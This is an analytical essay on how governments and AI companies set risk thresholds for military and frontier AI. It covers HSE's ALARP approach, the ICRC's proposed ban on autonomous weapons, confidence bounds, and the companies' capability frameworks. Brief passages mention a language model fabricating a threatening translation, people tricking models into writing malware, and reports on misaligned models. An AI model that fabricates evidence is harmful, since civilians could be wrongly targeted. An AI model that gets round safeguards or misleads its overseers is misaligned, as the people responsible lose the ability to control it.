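HSE's rules on transferred risk are stricter. If a safety measure moves the same hazard onto other people, the employer subtracts the new harm from the benefit. If it creates a different hazard, the employer must also reduce that hazard as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE's example is a scaffold fan, a platform that protects passers-by from falling objects but exposes the scaffolders who build it to the risk of a fall. The gun likewise creates a new hazard for pilots and passengers. Even if it saved ten soldiers, the army would still have to add any reasonably practicable safeguard,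 such as a link to air traffic control. HSE's rules would forbid the gun only if its risk, once properly controlled, were greater than the risk it prevented.

Some ethical theories of war impose a duty of "due care", which Blanchard and colleagues describe as requiring soldiers to accept greater danger themselves to reduce the danger to civilians. On this view, the army may not treat a soldier's life and a civilian's life as interchangeable when it adds up the risks. The duty does not specify how much extra danger soldiers must accept.

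Civil limits can also be too strict in wartime. A civilian in a besieged town might already have a 1 in 100 chance of being killed in a year. Suppose replacing artillery with a more precise weapon would cut this to 1 in 200. The risk would still be 50 times HSE's limit for the public, but keeping the artillery would leave the civilian in more danger. In wartime, assessors should therefore compare a weapon with whatever the army would otherwise use. This doesn't justify relaxing civil limits when soldiers train with the same weapon near a town at home.

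### Weighing a principle against a military interest

ALARP works best when people can express the sacrifice in money. Blanchard and colleagues suggest another method for judging how much risk a community will accept from an autonomous weapon. They use a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, who devised it to resolve conflicts between legal principles:

W = (Ix × Wx) / (Cy × Wy)

Ix measures how seriously the weapon would interfere with a principle, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Cy measures how important the competing interest, such as national security, is in the specific case. Wx and Wy are the weights that the community gives the principle and the interest in general. A result above 1 favours protecting the principle, and a result below 1 favours using the weapon.

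Suppose a government grades each factor as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4), and is considering an autonomous drone that hunts for military vehicles in a crowded town. The interference with the principle is serious (4), and the importance of destroying the vehicles is moderate (2). The government gives both the principle and national security the highest general weight (4). The result is (4 × 4) / (2 × 4) = 2, so the government should not use the drone. If the same drone hunted warships on the open sea, the interference would be light (1) and the result would be (1 × 4) / (2 × 4) = 0.5, so the government could use it.

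Blanchard and colleagues decline to assign numbers because there is no established regulation of autonomous weapons or agreement about how risky they are, and because numbers could seem arbitrary. Their caution is justified, since the choice of scale can decide the result. Suppose the interference is light, the principle has serious weight, and the competing interest is moderate on both measures. The table applies three scales to these judgements. The last uses values that Blanchard and colleagues mention as a possibility.

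| Light, moderate, serious | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | (1 × 3) / (2 × 2) | 0.75, use the weapon |
| 1, 2, 4 | (1 × 4) / (2 × 2) | 1, a tie |
| 2, 4, 16 | (2 × 16) / (4 × 4) | 2, protect the principle |

A government that wanted the weapon could therefore choose the first scale and present the result as a neutral calculation. The method can also count the same caution twice. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that assessors' attitudes to risk already affect how they measure the size of a risk, before anyone considers the community's values.

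The formula is still useful as a list of what a government must disclose: the principle at stake, how far the weapon would compromise it, and what the government expects in return. Some choices don't require numbers. If two drones are equally effective, the government should choose the one less likely to hit civilians.

### Legal limits on attack

The formula treats legal principles as weights, but some are limits. Under the principle of distinction, attackers may target only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, such as checking the target or waiting until a street is empty.

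Distinction is a limit, because no military gain can justify aiming at civilians. Blanchard and colleagues follow Alexy in describing legal principles as commands to achieve something as far as possible. That description fits the duty to take precautions much better than it fits distinction, because "feasible" allows for degrees, as "reasonably practicable" does.

Under the legal rule of proportionality, an attacker may weigh civilian harm only against the military advantage expected from the attack. Blanchard and colleagues give national security and strategic deterrence as examples of competing interests, but these are far broader than the advantage expected from one attack. A government may consider them when deciding whether to acquire a weapon. If a commander used them to judge a single strike, almost any number of civilian deaths could seem acceptable when weighed against the nation's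 survival.

Distinction does not require perfect accuracy. A commander who has taken every feasible step to check a target can make an honest mistake without breaking the law, so a threshold can allow an error rate above zero. But it is unlawful to use a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target. The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, partly because such weapons would be indiscriminate.

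A ministry should first check each use against the legal limits and apply the formula only to those that pass. Otherwise, placing a high enough value on national security could appear to justify an unlawful attack.

### Starr's division of labour

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that democratic institutions should choose the weights and limits, and that AI developers are taking over that choice.

Chauncey Starr, the engineer who proposed the limit for nuclear power, held that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with measuring the risk. He saw leaving the decision to technical experts as a sign of an autocratic society. He held this view even though he had helped develop the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima, agreed with the decision to use atomic weapons against Japan, and did his work on risk during the arms race with the Soviet Union. The Open University teaches a similar division, in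 which scientists measure risks and society as a whole decides which ones to tolerate.

Starr also distinguished two ways a society can value harm. It can add up the total, or give extra weight to harm that falls repeatedly on the same person. By the second method, one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. Starr thought that autocracies and military organisations rely too heavily on totals, while democracies use both methods. An army that looked only at totals might accept a surveillance system that repeatedly sent soldiers to search the same few families' homes, as long as the number of wrongful searches nationwide fell.

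According to Khlaaf and Myers West, companies and AI safety organisations have set their own risk limits because no public body has agreed on any. They say developers justify accepting more risk by claiming that the United States is in an arms race with China. They find the comparison with nuclear weapons misleading because outsiders struggle to verify claims about military AI, whereas a government can demonstrate a bomb by testing it. They also argue that lower standards could weaken the United States, because commercial models bring security flaws that an adversary could exploit. They want legislatures, courts and civil society to decide how many deaths are acceptable and whom the limits should protect.

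A company should not choose the risk limit for its own product. The historical argument for this is less persuasive, because Starr was himself a technologist who proposed a limit. Agreeing on risk tolerances can also take years or decades, and armies are already using AI. Secrecy is another obstacle, since the public can't examine a classified weapon. But a legislature could publicly set the highest tolerable rate of mistaken strikes and have officials with security clearance check whether a secret system meets it.

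### The cost of not deploying

Delay can also kill people. Suppose the army postpones the gun at the air base for a year of further tests, and ten more soldiers die that year than if the gun had been in service. The delay prevents at most one civilian death on average. An official who counted only the harm the gun might cause would call the delay a success. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* notes that people must balance safety against the benefits they would otherwise forgo.

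A country that waits for proof of safety might let a rival deploy similar AI systems first, which would raise the stakes further. Suppose losing a war would cause 100,000 deaths, and an AI system would reduce the chance of losing by a tenth of a percentage point. The system would prevent 100 deaths on average, which could justify a considerable risk of accidents.

People can distrust a technology too much as well as too little. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes "trust gaps", periods when a technology works better than people believe. According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Emil Michael, the US Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, thinks his department has historically used too little AI.

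The Department of War (2026), the US administration's current name for the Department of Defense, prioritized speed in a January memorandum on AI strategy. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He told officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war" and to eliminate "blockers" in areas that included testing and certification. He wanted the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and ordered that contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use".

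The memorandum requires officials to measure the speed of deployment of AI systems, their use and their effect on missions. Its public text sets no limit on the harm the systems may cause.

Hegseth's judgement may well be right for software that schedules truck repairs, where a mistake does little harm. But he stated it as a general rule, without estimating either risk for any particular system, so it would also apply to software that selects targets. And if falling behind is always worse, no estimate of harm could ever justify keeping a system out of service.

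Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that the department needed to remove many barriers, but they are concerned that it has not built up its ability to evaluate what it deploys. They report that US forces used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir's Maven system, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. In June, a presidential memorandum made the reliability and control of AI one of its four pillars, but it made no office responsible for this and directed no funding to it.

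Kane and Chaudhry also argue that rushed testing can be self-defeating, because soldiers learn to distrust a model and stop using it if nobody has worked out how it fails. The department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. This shows that an order to move quickly may not produce working systems on time, though it does not prove that faster deployment fails.

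Officials should examine the expected benefits as critically as the risks. The estimate of ten lives saved at the air base depends on the gun stopping as many drones as its manufacturer promises. If it prevented only half as many deaths, a year's delay would lead to five more deaths instead of ten. The army may also have options between full use and none, such as using the gun only when the surrounding airspace is closed while testing continues.

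### Human performance as the baseline

One argument holds that human performance is the only fair baseline for an AI system, because people usually have to do the job if an army rejects the machine. Horowitz notes that tired, angry or undertrained people make mistakes that cost lives, and that algorithms might do better. Suppose the crews at the air base wrongly identify three aircraft in 100 as hostile, while the AI system wrongly identifies one in 100. An official who insisted on one in 1,000 would reject the system and keep crews who make this mistake three times as often as the system does.

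Khlaaf and Myers West reply that the comparison confuses how well a system does its job with the harm it causes when it fails. They point out that such a comparison hardly arose in nuclear power, because no amount of human labour could replace a reactor. They also cite research on driverless cars in which misleading comparisons with human drivers excused unreliable AI.

Two translators with the same error rate can pose different risks. A human interpreter and a language model might each get 5% of intercepted phrases wrong. When a phrase is unclear, the interpreter may mark it as inaudible, while the model may produce a fluent but made-up sentence that sounds like a threat. Of these two errors, only the made-up threat is likely to put someone on a target list.

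Khlaaf and Myers West report that Israeli forces have used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls in Gaza, despite evidence that such models perform poorly in Arabic. Another Israeli algorithm estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data. It did not account for phones that were switched off or for children without phones, whom an officer picturing the families in a building would be unlikely to overlook.

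Even so, the human record is relevant. HSE itself tells employers to compare a safeguard with the present situation. If an army rejects a machine for failing to meet a limit that its soldiers also fail to meet, it should at least try to reduce the soldiers' errors.

A better test would compare people and machines on each serious kind of error and set an absolute limit on the worst harm. The machine could make fewer errors than the crews but kill far more people if, for example, the crews' three errors in 100 all involved small private planes and the machine's one error involved an airliner with 200 people on board.

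### Whom experts would trust to set the limits

In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts who should choose the limits for AI. The researchers, from the University of Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, published the results in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). Respondents rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

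| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts' distrust of companies fits their other answers. They strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). They also supported ALARP's central idea, that companies should reduce risks in the middle region unless the cost is grossly disproportionate (0.90).

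The respondents were less sure how to justify a particular limit. They mildly supported using expert opinion, limits from other industries, and cost-benefit comparisons, rating each about 0.6. They were neutral (−0.02) about using the risks people accept in everyday life, which was the basis of Starr's limit for nuclear power. They were also neutral (0.00) about a strict rule barring companies from deploying any system above the threshold. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to the unreliability of current risk estimates.

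The survey was not about defence, and many respondents belonged to the OECD's own network of AI experts. Schuett and colleagues also warn that asking how thresholds should be designed may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The case against letting governments decide alone is probably stronger in defence, because a ministry that sets the limit may also want the weapon, pay for it and classify the evidence about its safety.

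Panels would be harder to assemble for weapons than for civilian AI. The experts wanted input from the people most affected (1.04), but for a weapon these may be civilians in an enemy country. Blanchard and colleagues also want a forum of many stakeholders to decide, but admit that the community it should represent is difficult to define. Humanitarian organisations could speak for some of the civilians, though nobody elected them.

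Whoever sets the limit, someone must check that armed forces respect it. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. A congressional watchdog found that some military AI projects do not closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Outsiders may also struggle to check. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that in November, after President Trump ordered a rebrand of the Pentagon's main AI office, experts urged it to give the public more information.

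## Adjusting for weak knowledge of the system

Officials have to compare a government's risk limit with an estimate of the system's risk, and two equal estimates can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose an army tests two armed drones and will accept only those that pick the wrong target in no more than 1% of uses. One picks the wrong target once in 200 trials and the other 50 times in 10,000. Both have an observed error rate of 0.5%, but the first is much more likely to have tested below the limit by luck.

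The army can account for this by comparing its limit with the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that remains plausible after the test. The table adds two more drones, one of which never failed.

| Failures | Trials | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Verdict at a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.5% | 2.4% | Reject |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.63% | Accept |
| 0 | 30 | 0% | 9.5% | Reject |
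| 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.17% | Accept |

The bound for the drone with no failures uses the same formula as the bound for the vehicle tool. For the drone with ten failures, the bound is the failure rate at which a test would produce ten or fewer failures only 5% of the time. That rate is about 0.17%, or an average of 17 failures in 10,000 trials.

The army rejects the only drone with a perfect record because 30 trials are too few to show that it is safe enough. A drone that picks the wrong target once in 20 uses would still get through 30 trials without a failure 21% of the time. Even a perfect score in 30 trials leaves the bound at 9.5%, so no result could have satisfied the army. The drone would need 299 trials in a row without a failure. Its rejection means that the army should test it further, not that it is dangerous.

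### What a confidence bound leaves out

A confidence bound accounts for chance in the sample, but not for a sample taken from the wrong place. The army's vehicle tool raised 3,000 correct flags in its test, which gave bounds of 1 in 1,000 on its error rate and 0.365 on mistaken strikes a year (still illustrative numbers). Suppose the army then learns that all the test images came from another region. In the region where it plans to use the tool, buses carry luggage on the roof under dark tarpaulins and look like troop carriers from above.

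The bound no longer holds in the new region. If the tool were wrong about one flag in 100 there, it would cause 3.65 strikes a year. Testing the tool on ten times as many images from the old region would lower the bound to 1 in 10,000 but wouldn't show how well it handles tarpaulins. A local trial would be far more useful, because in 15 days the tool would raise 3,000 flags that analysts could check without anyone acting on them.

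In *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, risk researcher Terje Aven writes a probability as P(A | K), the probability of event A given background knowledge K. In one example, the probability of an event is below one in ten million, given an assumption. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the assumption is false, and that the event would then happen once in 1,000 uses. The overall probability is then about 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. That is a hundred times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the assumption is wrong.

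The army may not be able to put a number on that chance. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, argue that some of the uncertainty about AI, especially about general-purpose systems, cannot be meaningfully quantified. For example, people can foresee that someone will trick a language model into writing malicious software, but it is unclear how they could assign this a probability before the model is widely used. They may also be unable to say who would be harmed, because they don't know what the model will be used for.

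According to Aven's slides, an analyst can always assign a subjective probability but must also report the strength of the knowledge behind it.

### Grading background knowledge

*Improving risk characterisations in practical situations by highlighting knowledge aspects* (Aven, 2017) applied this idea to risk matrices, and Blanchard and colleagues adopted it for autonomous weapons. Assessors grade their background knowledge as strong, medium or weak by answering five questions. The table gives the answers for the vehicle tool in two hypothetical situations.

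| Question | Test images from the same region | Test images from another region |
|---|---|---|
| Are there enough relevant data? | 3,000 checked local flags | No local flags |
| Are the assumptions sound? | Vehicles and weather match the test | Nobody has checked that the buses look alike |
| Do the assessors understand the system and its surroundings? | Their earlier forecasts of its errors were accurate | They have made no local forecasts |
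| Do experts agree? | Analysts and developers agree | Analysts who know the region have doubts |
| Has anyone looked for surprises that the existing knowledge would miss? | A separate team has looked | Nobody has looked |
| **Grade** | **Strong** | **Weak** |

Blanchard and colleagues don't explain how to combine the answers. Averaging them would be unwise, since four good answers could produce a high average despite one fatal gap. A cautious army could base the grade on the worst answer.

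The assessors then adjust the likelihood. In Blanchard and colleagues' example, an autonomous weapon has a low probability (0–20%) of attacking the wrong target, but the knowledge behind this estimate is weak. This risk could then be equivalent to the risk of an adversarial attack on the weapon that has a probability of 20–40% based on strong knowledge. In effect, weak knowledge moves the first risk up one probability band, which can turn a negligible risk into a high one on their grid.

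### How far to move, and what to count

Raising a rating by one band changes the likelihood by an arbitrary amount. On Blanchard and colleagues' grid, a one-in-a-million likelihood of harm would rise to at least 20%, an increase by a factor of 200,000. A 70% likelihood would move to the top band and increase by a factor of 1.4 at most, though the quality of the evidence could be the same in both cases. The adjustment can also have no effect. On the US military's grid, the vehicle tool's 31% chance of a strike in a year is already in the highest band, so even very weak knowledge would leave its rating unchanged. The example also does not show what to do when knowledge is medium.

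Multiplying the estimate by a factor based on experience would be better. Suppose the army had moved five earlier imagery tools to new regions, and their error rates had risen two- to eightfold. Multiplying the vehicle tool's bound by eight would give 2.9 strikes a year. Five tools is a small sample, but the army could revise the factor as it gained experience, whereas the width of a band never changes in response to evidence.

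The method can also count the same uncertainty twice. The drone that passed 30 trials has an upper bound of 9.5% because the sample is small. If an assessor enters that bound in the matrix, then grades the knowledge as weak because the sample is small and raises the band, the small sample is counted twice. Assessors can avoid this by entering a best estimate and letting the grade account for all the uncertainty, or by entering the bound and grading only what it leaves out. Under the second approach, they could still justifiably raise the vehicle tool's band because its images came from another region, since the bound doesn't cover the change of region.

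The grade is itself subjective, although Blanchard and colleagues hope that grading will make the subjectivity of risk assessments more visible. A speaker in a University of Stavanger podcast (2025) describes an analyst who estimates a likelihood below 1% and calls the supporting knowledge strong, and points out that this is a judgement, not an objective measurement. A ministry that wants a weapon has a reason to call its knowledge strong, so it should ask people outside the project to do the grading and show officials the five answers as well as the grade.

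In a simpler test from Aven's slides, food is safe if the probability of harm is small enough and the knowledge behind that probability is strong enough. An army using this test would not need to decide how far to move a likelihood, because weak knowledge alone would fail the vehicle tool. But if the army demanded equally strong knowledge for every system, it would also reject software that schedules truck repairs, so the required strength should rise with the severity of the harm.

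### Four rules for deciding under uncertainty

Assessors who agree about the evidence may still disagree about what to do with it. The Society for Risk Analysis (2015) describes predictions of rare events with very large uncertainties as questions that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. Officials still have to decide, and their decision can depend on which rule they use.

Suppose a defence ministry must protect hospitals from a hostile computer program that shuts down their equipment. It has four options: a repair program that spreads itself between computers, a new AI agent that works only on hospital networks, an older automatic filter, and human teams without AI. The table gives illustrative figures for how many patients would die in a year under each option, including those the option failed to protect.

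| Option | Average estimate | Upper bound on the average | Worst plausible year | Can the ministry stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-spreading repair program | 2 | 30 | 500 | No |
| New AI agent | 4 | 20 | 200 | Yes |
| Older filter | 6 | 9 | 60 | Yes |
| Human teams | 10 | 14 | 20 | Yes |

A ministry that minimises the average estimate would release the self-spreading program. One that minimises the upper bound would use the older filter, and one that minimises deaths in the worst year would rely on human teams. A precautionary rule would exclude any option that could cause irreversible harm. A ministry following that rule would reject the self-spreading program, because nobody could recall it after discovering a fault, and choose the new agent, which has the lowest average of the remaining options.

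Minimising the average saves the most lives over many decisions if the estimates are unbiased. But estimates for new systems are often the least reliable, and an optimistic developer can make a poorly tested system look best. Comparing systems by the upper bound protects against this and gives the developer a reason to test. If further trials lowered the new agent's bound from 20 to 8, the agent would rank ahead of the filter.

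The worst-case rule doesn't account for likelihood. In this example, following it would lead to six more deaths a year on average than using the new agent, in order to avoid a disaster that might be extremely unlikely. The ministry would also have to change its choice if someone thought of a way for the human teams to shut down every hospital at once, even if the chance of this were one in a billion.

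Precaution needs a careful definition of "irreversible", since every death is irreversible and people would die under all four options. The ministry should ask whether it could notice a mistake and stop further harm. If so, it can learn from experience, so it can act on an upper bound, or on an average estimate when mistakes are minor. Otherwise, it should demand strong knowledge before it acts, because it might have no chance to learn from its first mistake.

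### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to take a precautionary approach to autonomous weapons. In May 2021, it recommended a ban on unpredictable ones, according to its *Autonomous weapons*. It also wants to prohibit those that target people and restrict all others.

The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (March 2024) proposed treaty wording that would bar states from developing, stockpiling, transferring or using an autonomous weapon unless its user can meet two requirements. The user would have to be able to understand, predict and explain how the weapon will function in any normal or expected circumstances, in particular what will trigger it to use force, and to predict and limit its effects as the law requires.

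The ICRC counts even a simple landmine as an autonomous weapon, but its proposal does not cover the vehicle tool, which only advises an analyst.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) bases the legal argument on the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons. The ICRC says using a weapon whose output a person cannot understand, predict or explain amounts to "blind firing". It is especially concerned about weapons that continue to learn after activation and about swarms, whose members may together behave in ways nobody designed.

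Part of this argument challenges the idea of a numerical threshold. The ICRC notes that people can predict some complex swarms only through probability distributions that depend on what the swarm encounters, and it doubts that a commander could then reasonably anticipate the effects. Commanders also rely on probabilities when they fire artillery, but shells scatter around a point the commander chose, whereas a swarm's targets depend on who or what passes its sensors. A probability can be adequate for an attack if it comes from tests in similar conditions, but it is much less informative if the conditions are new.

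### Is a ban on unpredictability too broad?

Blanchard and colleagues object that predictability is a spectrum, so it is hard to say which weapons the ban would cover. They add that a highly unpredictable weapon, or a component of one, might be acceptable under certain conditions if its actual impact were negligible. For example, an interceptor that protects a warship might take a flight path that nobody could foresee. If it could attack only incoming missiles, and only over empty sea, the unpredictable path might do no harm.

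The ICRC could answer that many legal rules draw a line across a spectrum. Blood alcohol varies continuously, for example, but countries still set a limit for drivers. The ICRC's proposal requires users to predict effects only "with a reasonable degree of certainty", but it gives no number or test for what is reasonable. States could supply a test by requiring evidence, from the conditions in which they would use the weapon, that the upper bound on wrongful attacks is below a stated limit. The ICRC might resist this, because it says commanders must ensure that all possible strikes comply with the law.

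The ICRC could reply to the point about negligible impact that nobody can know a weapon's impact is negligible without predicting its effects. This is persuasive for a weapon that roams a town but weaker for the interceptor, because limits on its targets and area can bound the harm even if nobody can predict its path. The ICRC recommends such limits for the weapons it would still allow, including limits on how long they operate and how many targets they attack. A ban focused on what triggers an attack and what the weapon can hit would meet most of the objection. The draft's broader requirement to predict how the weapon "will function" could prohibit the interceptor with no humanitarian benefit.

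The ICRC also argues from history that states should act early. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had used them on the battlefield, and the ICRC considers this one of the most successful weapons bans. States restricted landmines in 1980, tightened the restrictions in 1996, and agreed to ban anti-personnel mines only in 1997. Some military powers still refuse to give these mines up before their potential adversaries do. The comparison with lasers is imperfect because armies already use autonomous weapons against missiles and radars. It fits learning weapons and complex swarms better, to the extent that armies don't yet depend on them.

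### The UN talks in late 2026

In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called on states to agree on bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons by 2026. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that they renewed the appeal in August 2026 and warned that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target people autonomously. Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) confirms that unpredictable weapons were still one of the two types they wanted to prohibit.

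States missed the deadline when a Geneva conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that bans blinding lasers, ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so a few can block a proposal that most support. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

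Jurist attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames Russia for blocking formal negotiations.

The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide whether to make it binding only after it is drafted. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Until states agree on something stronger, each government will decide for itself how much unpredictability to accept, within the existing ban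 on indiscriminate weapons.

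## Using a model's capabilities as a stand-in for risk

Unlike the vehicle tool, a general-purpose language model has too many uses for its developer to estimate how often each will cause harm. The companies that build the most advanced models therefore mostly judge them by capability thresholds, levels of measured ability that trigger safeguards. For example, a company might restrict access to any model that can break into a well-defended computer network without human help.

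A capability threshold leaves out much of what determines risk. Two equally capable models pose very different risks if anyone can download one and only 50 vetted engineers can use the other. The threshold also reveals little about reliability. A model too weak to help anyone build a weapon could still garble an intelligence report, so a defence ministry can't conclude that a model below every threshold is safe for choosing targets.

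### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

In a paper also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, explained how the two kinds of threshold could work together. They compared three things a company could measure. The amount of computation used to train a model is easy to measure and even to forecast, but it is a poor proxy for risk, so they would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look. Capabilities are a better proxy. Risk itself is the ideal measure, but estimates of it are highly unreliable.

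One recommended approach is for a company to start with a risk threshold, such as a limit on how much an AI model may raise the likelihood that criminals cause a given amount of damage. The company then builds a risk model, which traces how a capability could lead to harm. It uses the risk model to look for the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit, and that level becomes the capability threshold. It also uses the risk model to look for safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

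Suppose a government will tolerate one additional successful attack on a hospital network a year, and criminals would use a model in 200 attempts a year (illustrative numbers). The most the model could be allowed to raise the chance of success per attempt is then half a percentage point (1 in 200). If earlier tests suggest that models reach this limit once they can complete ten steps of a simulated attack, the capability threshold is ten steps. A safeguard that kept out 90% of the criminals would leave only 20 attempts, so the limit would rise to five percentage points and the company could accept a more capable model.

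The main argument for starting with risk is that a company has to say, before it has a finished product to sell, how much harm it will accept. It can also replace a safeguard with a better one without changing the limit. But because risk estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues concluded that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, and that companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

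This advice assumed that capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk. They probably still are, but the gap has narrowed. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than the company would like. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its threshold for help with biological weapons, but treated the model as if it did. Companies increasingly take precautions against capabilities they cannot rule out. This is safer than waiting for proof, but outsiders learn less about what a model can do.

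### The companies' current rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish their thresholds in a framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) published version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025, and in April 2026 added another type of threshold, the tracked capability level, in some domains. The table paraphrases the main thresholds, using version 3.0 for Google DeepMind.

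| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
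| Biological and chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make known types, or can replace the scarce experts needed for new ones | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or does all the engineering without people | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
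| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or helps to double the rate of AI progress | Delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could open new ones. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, but it gives no figure for "severe scale", so an outsider can't check whether a model has reached that level.

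In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached its Critical threshold for cyber abilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company paused work and slowed the model down, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). Eleven days later, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI released the model in early September, according to *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The threshold made the company pause and add monitoring, but a company that sets its own limit can also revise it just as a product approaches it.

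Anthropic has moved furthest from a fixed limit. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised in its first policy, in 2023, to pause development if safeguards fell behind. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it still promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Since February 2026, that promise has depended on what its competitors do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the world could become less safe. It now lists what every developer should do at each threshold, but commits itself to these measures only in certain cases. For example, it would delay development if it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained.

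The argument about competitors has merit, but it can excuse serious risks. Suppose four companies offer models that give a terrorist the same help. Withdrawing one model would change little because three would remain, so each company could truthfully say it adds almost no risk, even though together they have made an attack much more likely. Anthropic partly addresses this problem. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, and its board and an independent trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors.

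Anthropic also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Each report assesses the risk left after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it, which makes the policy closer to risk assessment than a list of abilities would be. However, *Risk Report* (2026) expresses likelihood in its main claims about misaligned models with words such as "very unlikely" and "low", which two readers could interpret as very different probabilities.

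A model can also cross a capability threshold while the risk it poses is low. On 5 November, the independent evaluator METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the models that Anthropic had in July. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, basing this on what it expected from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). An early warning should come while risk is still low, so crossing the threshold doesn't by itself mean that a model is too dangerous to use.

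### Harm levels in law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws on advanced AI models, set numerical thresholds for severity. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), both laws cover risks that could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Under SB 53, the harm must come from a single incident.

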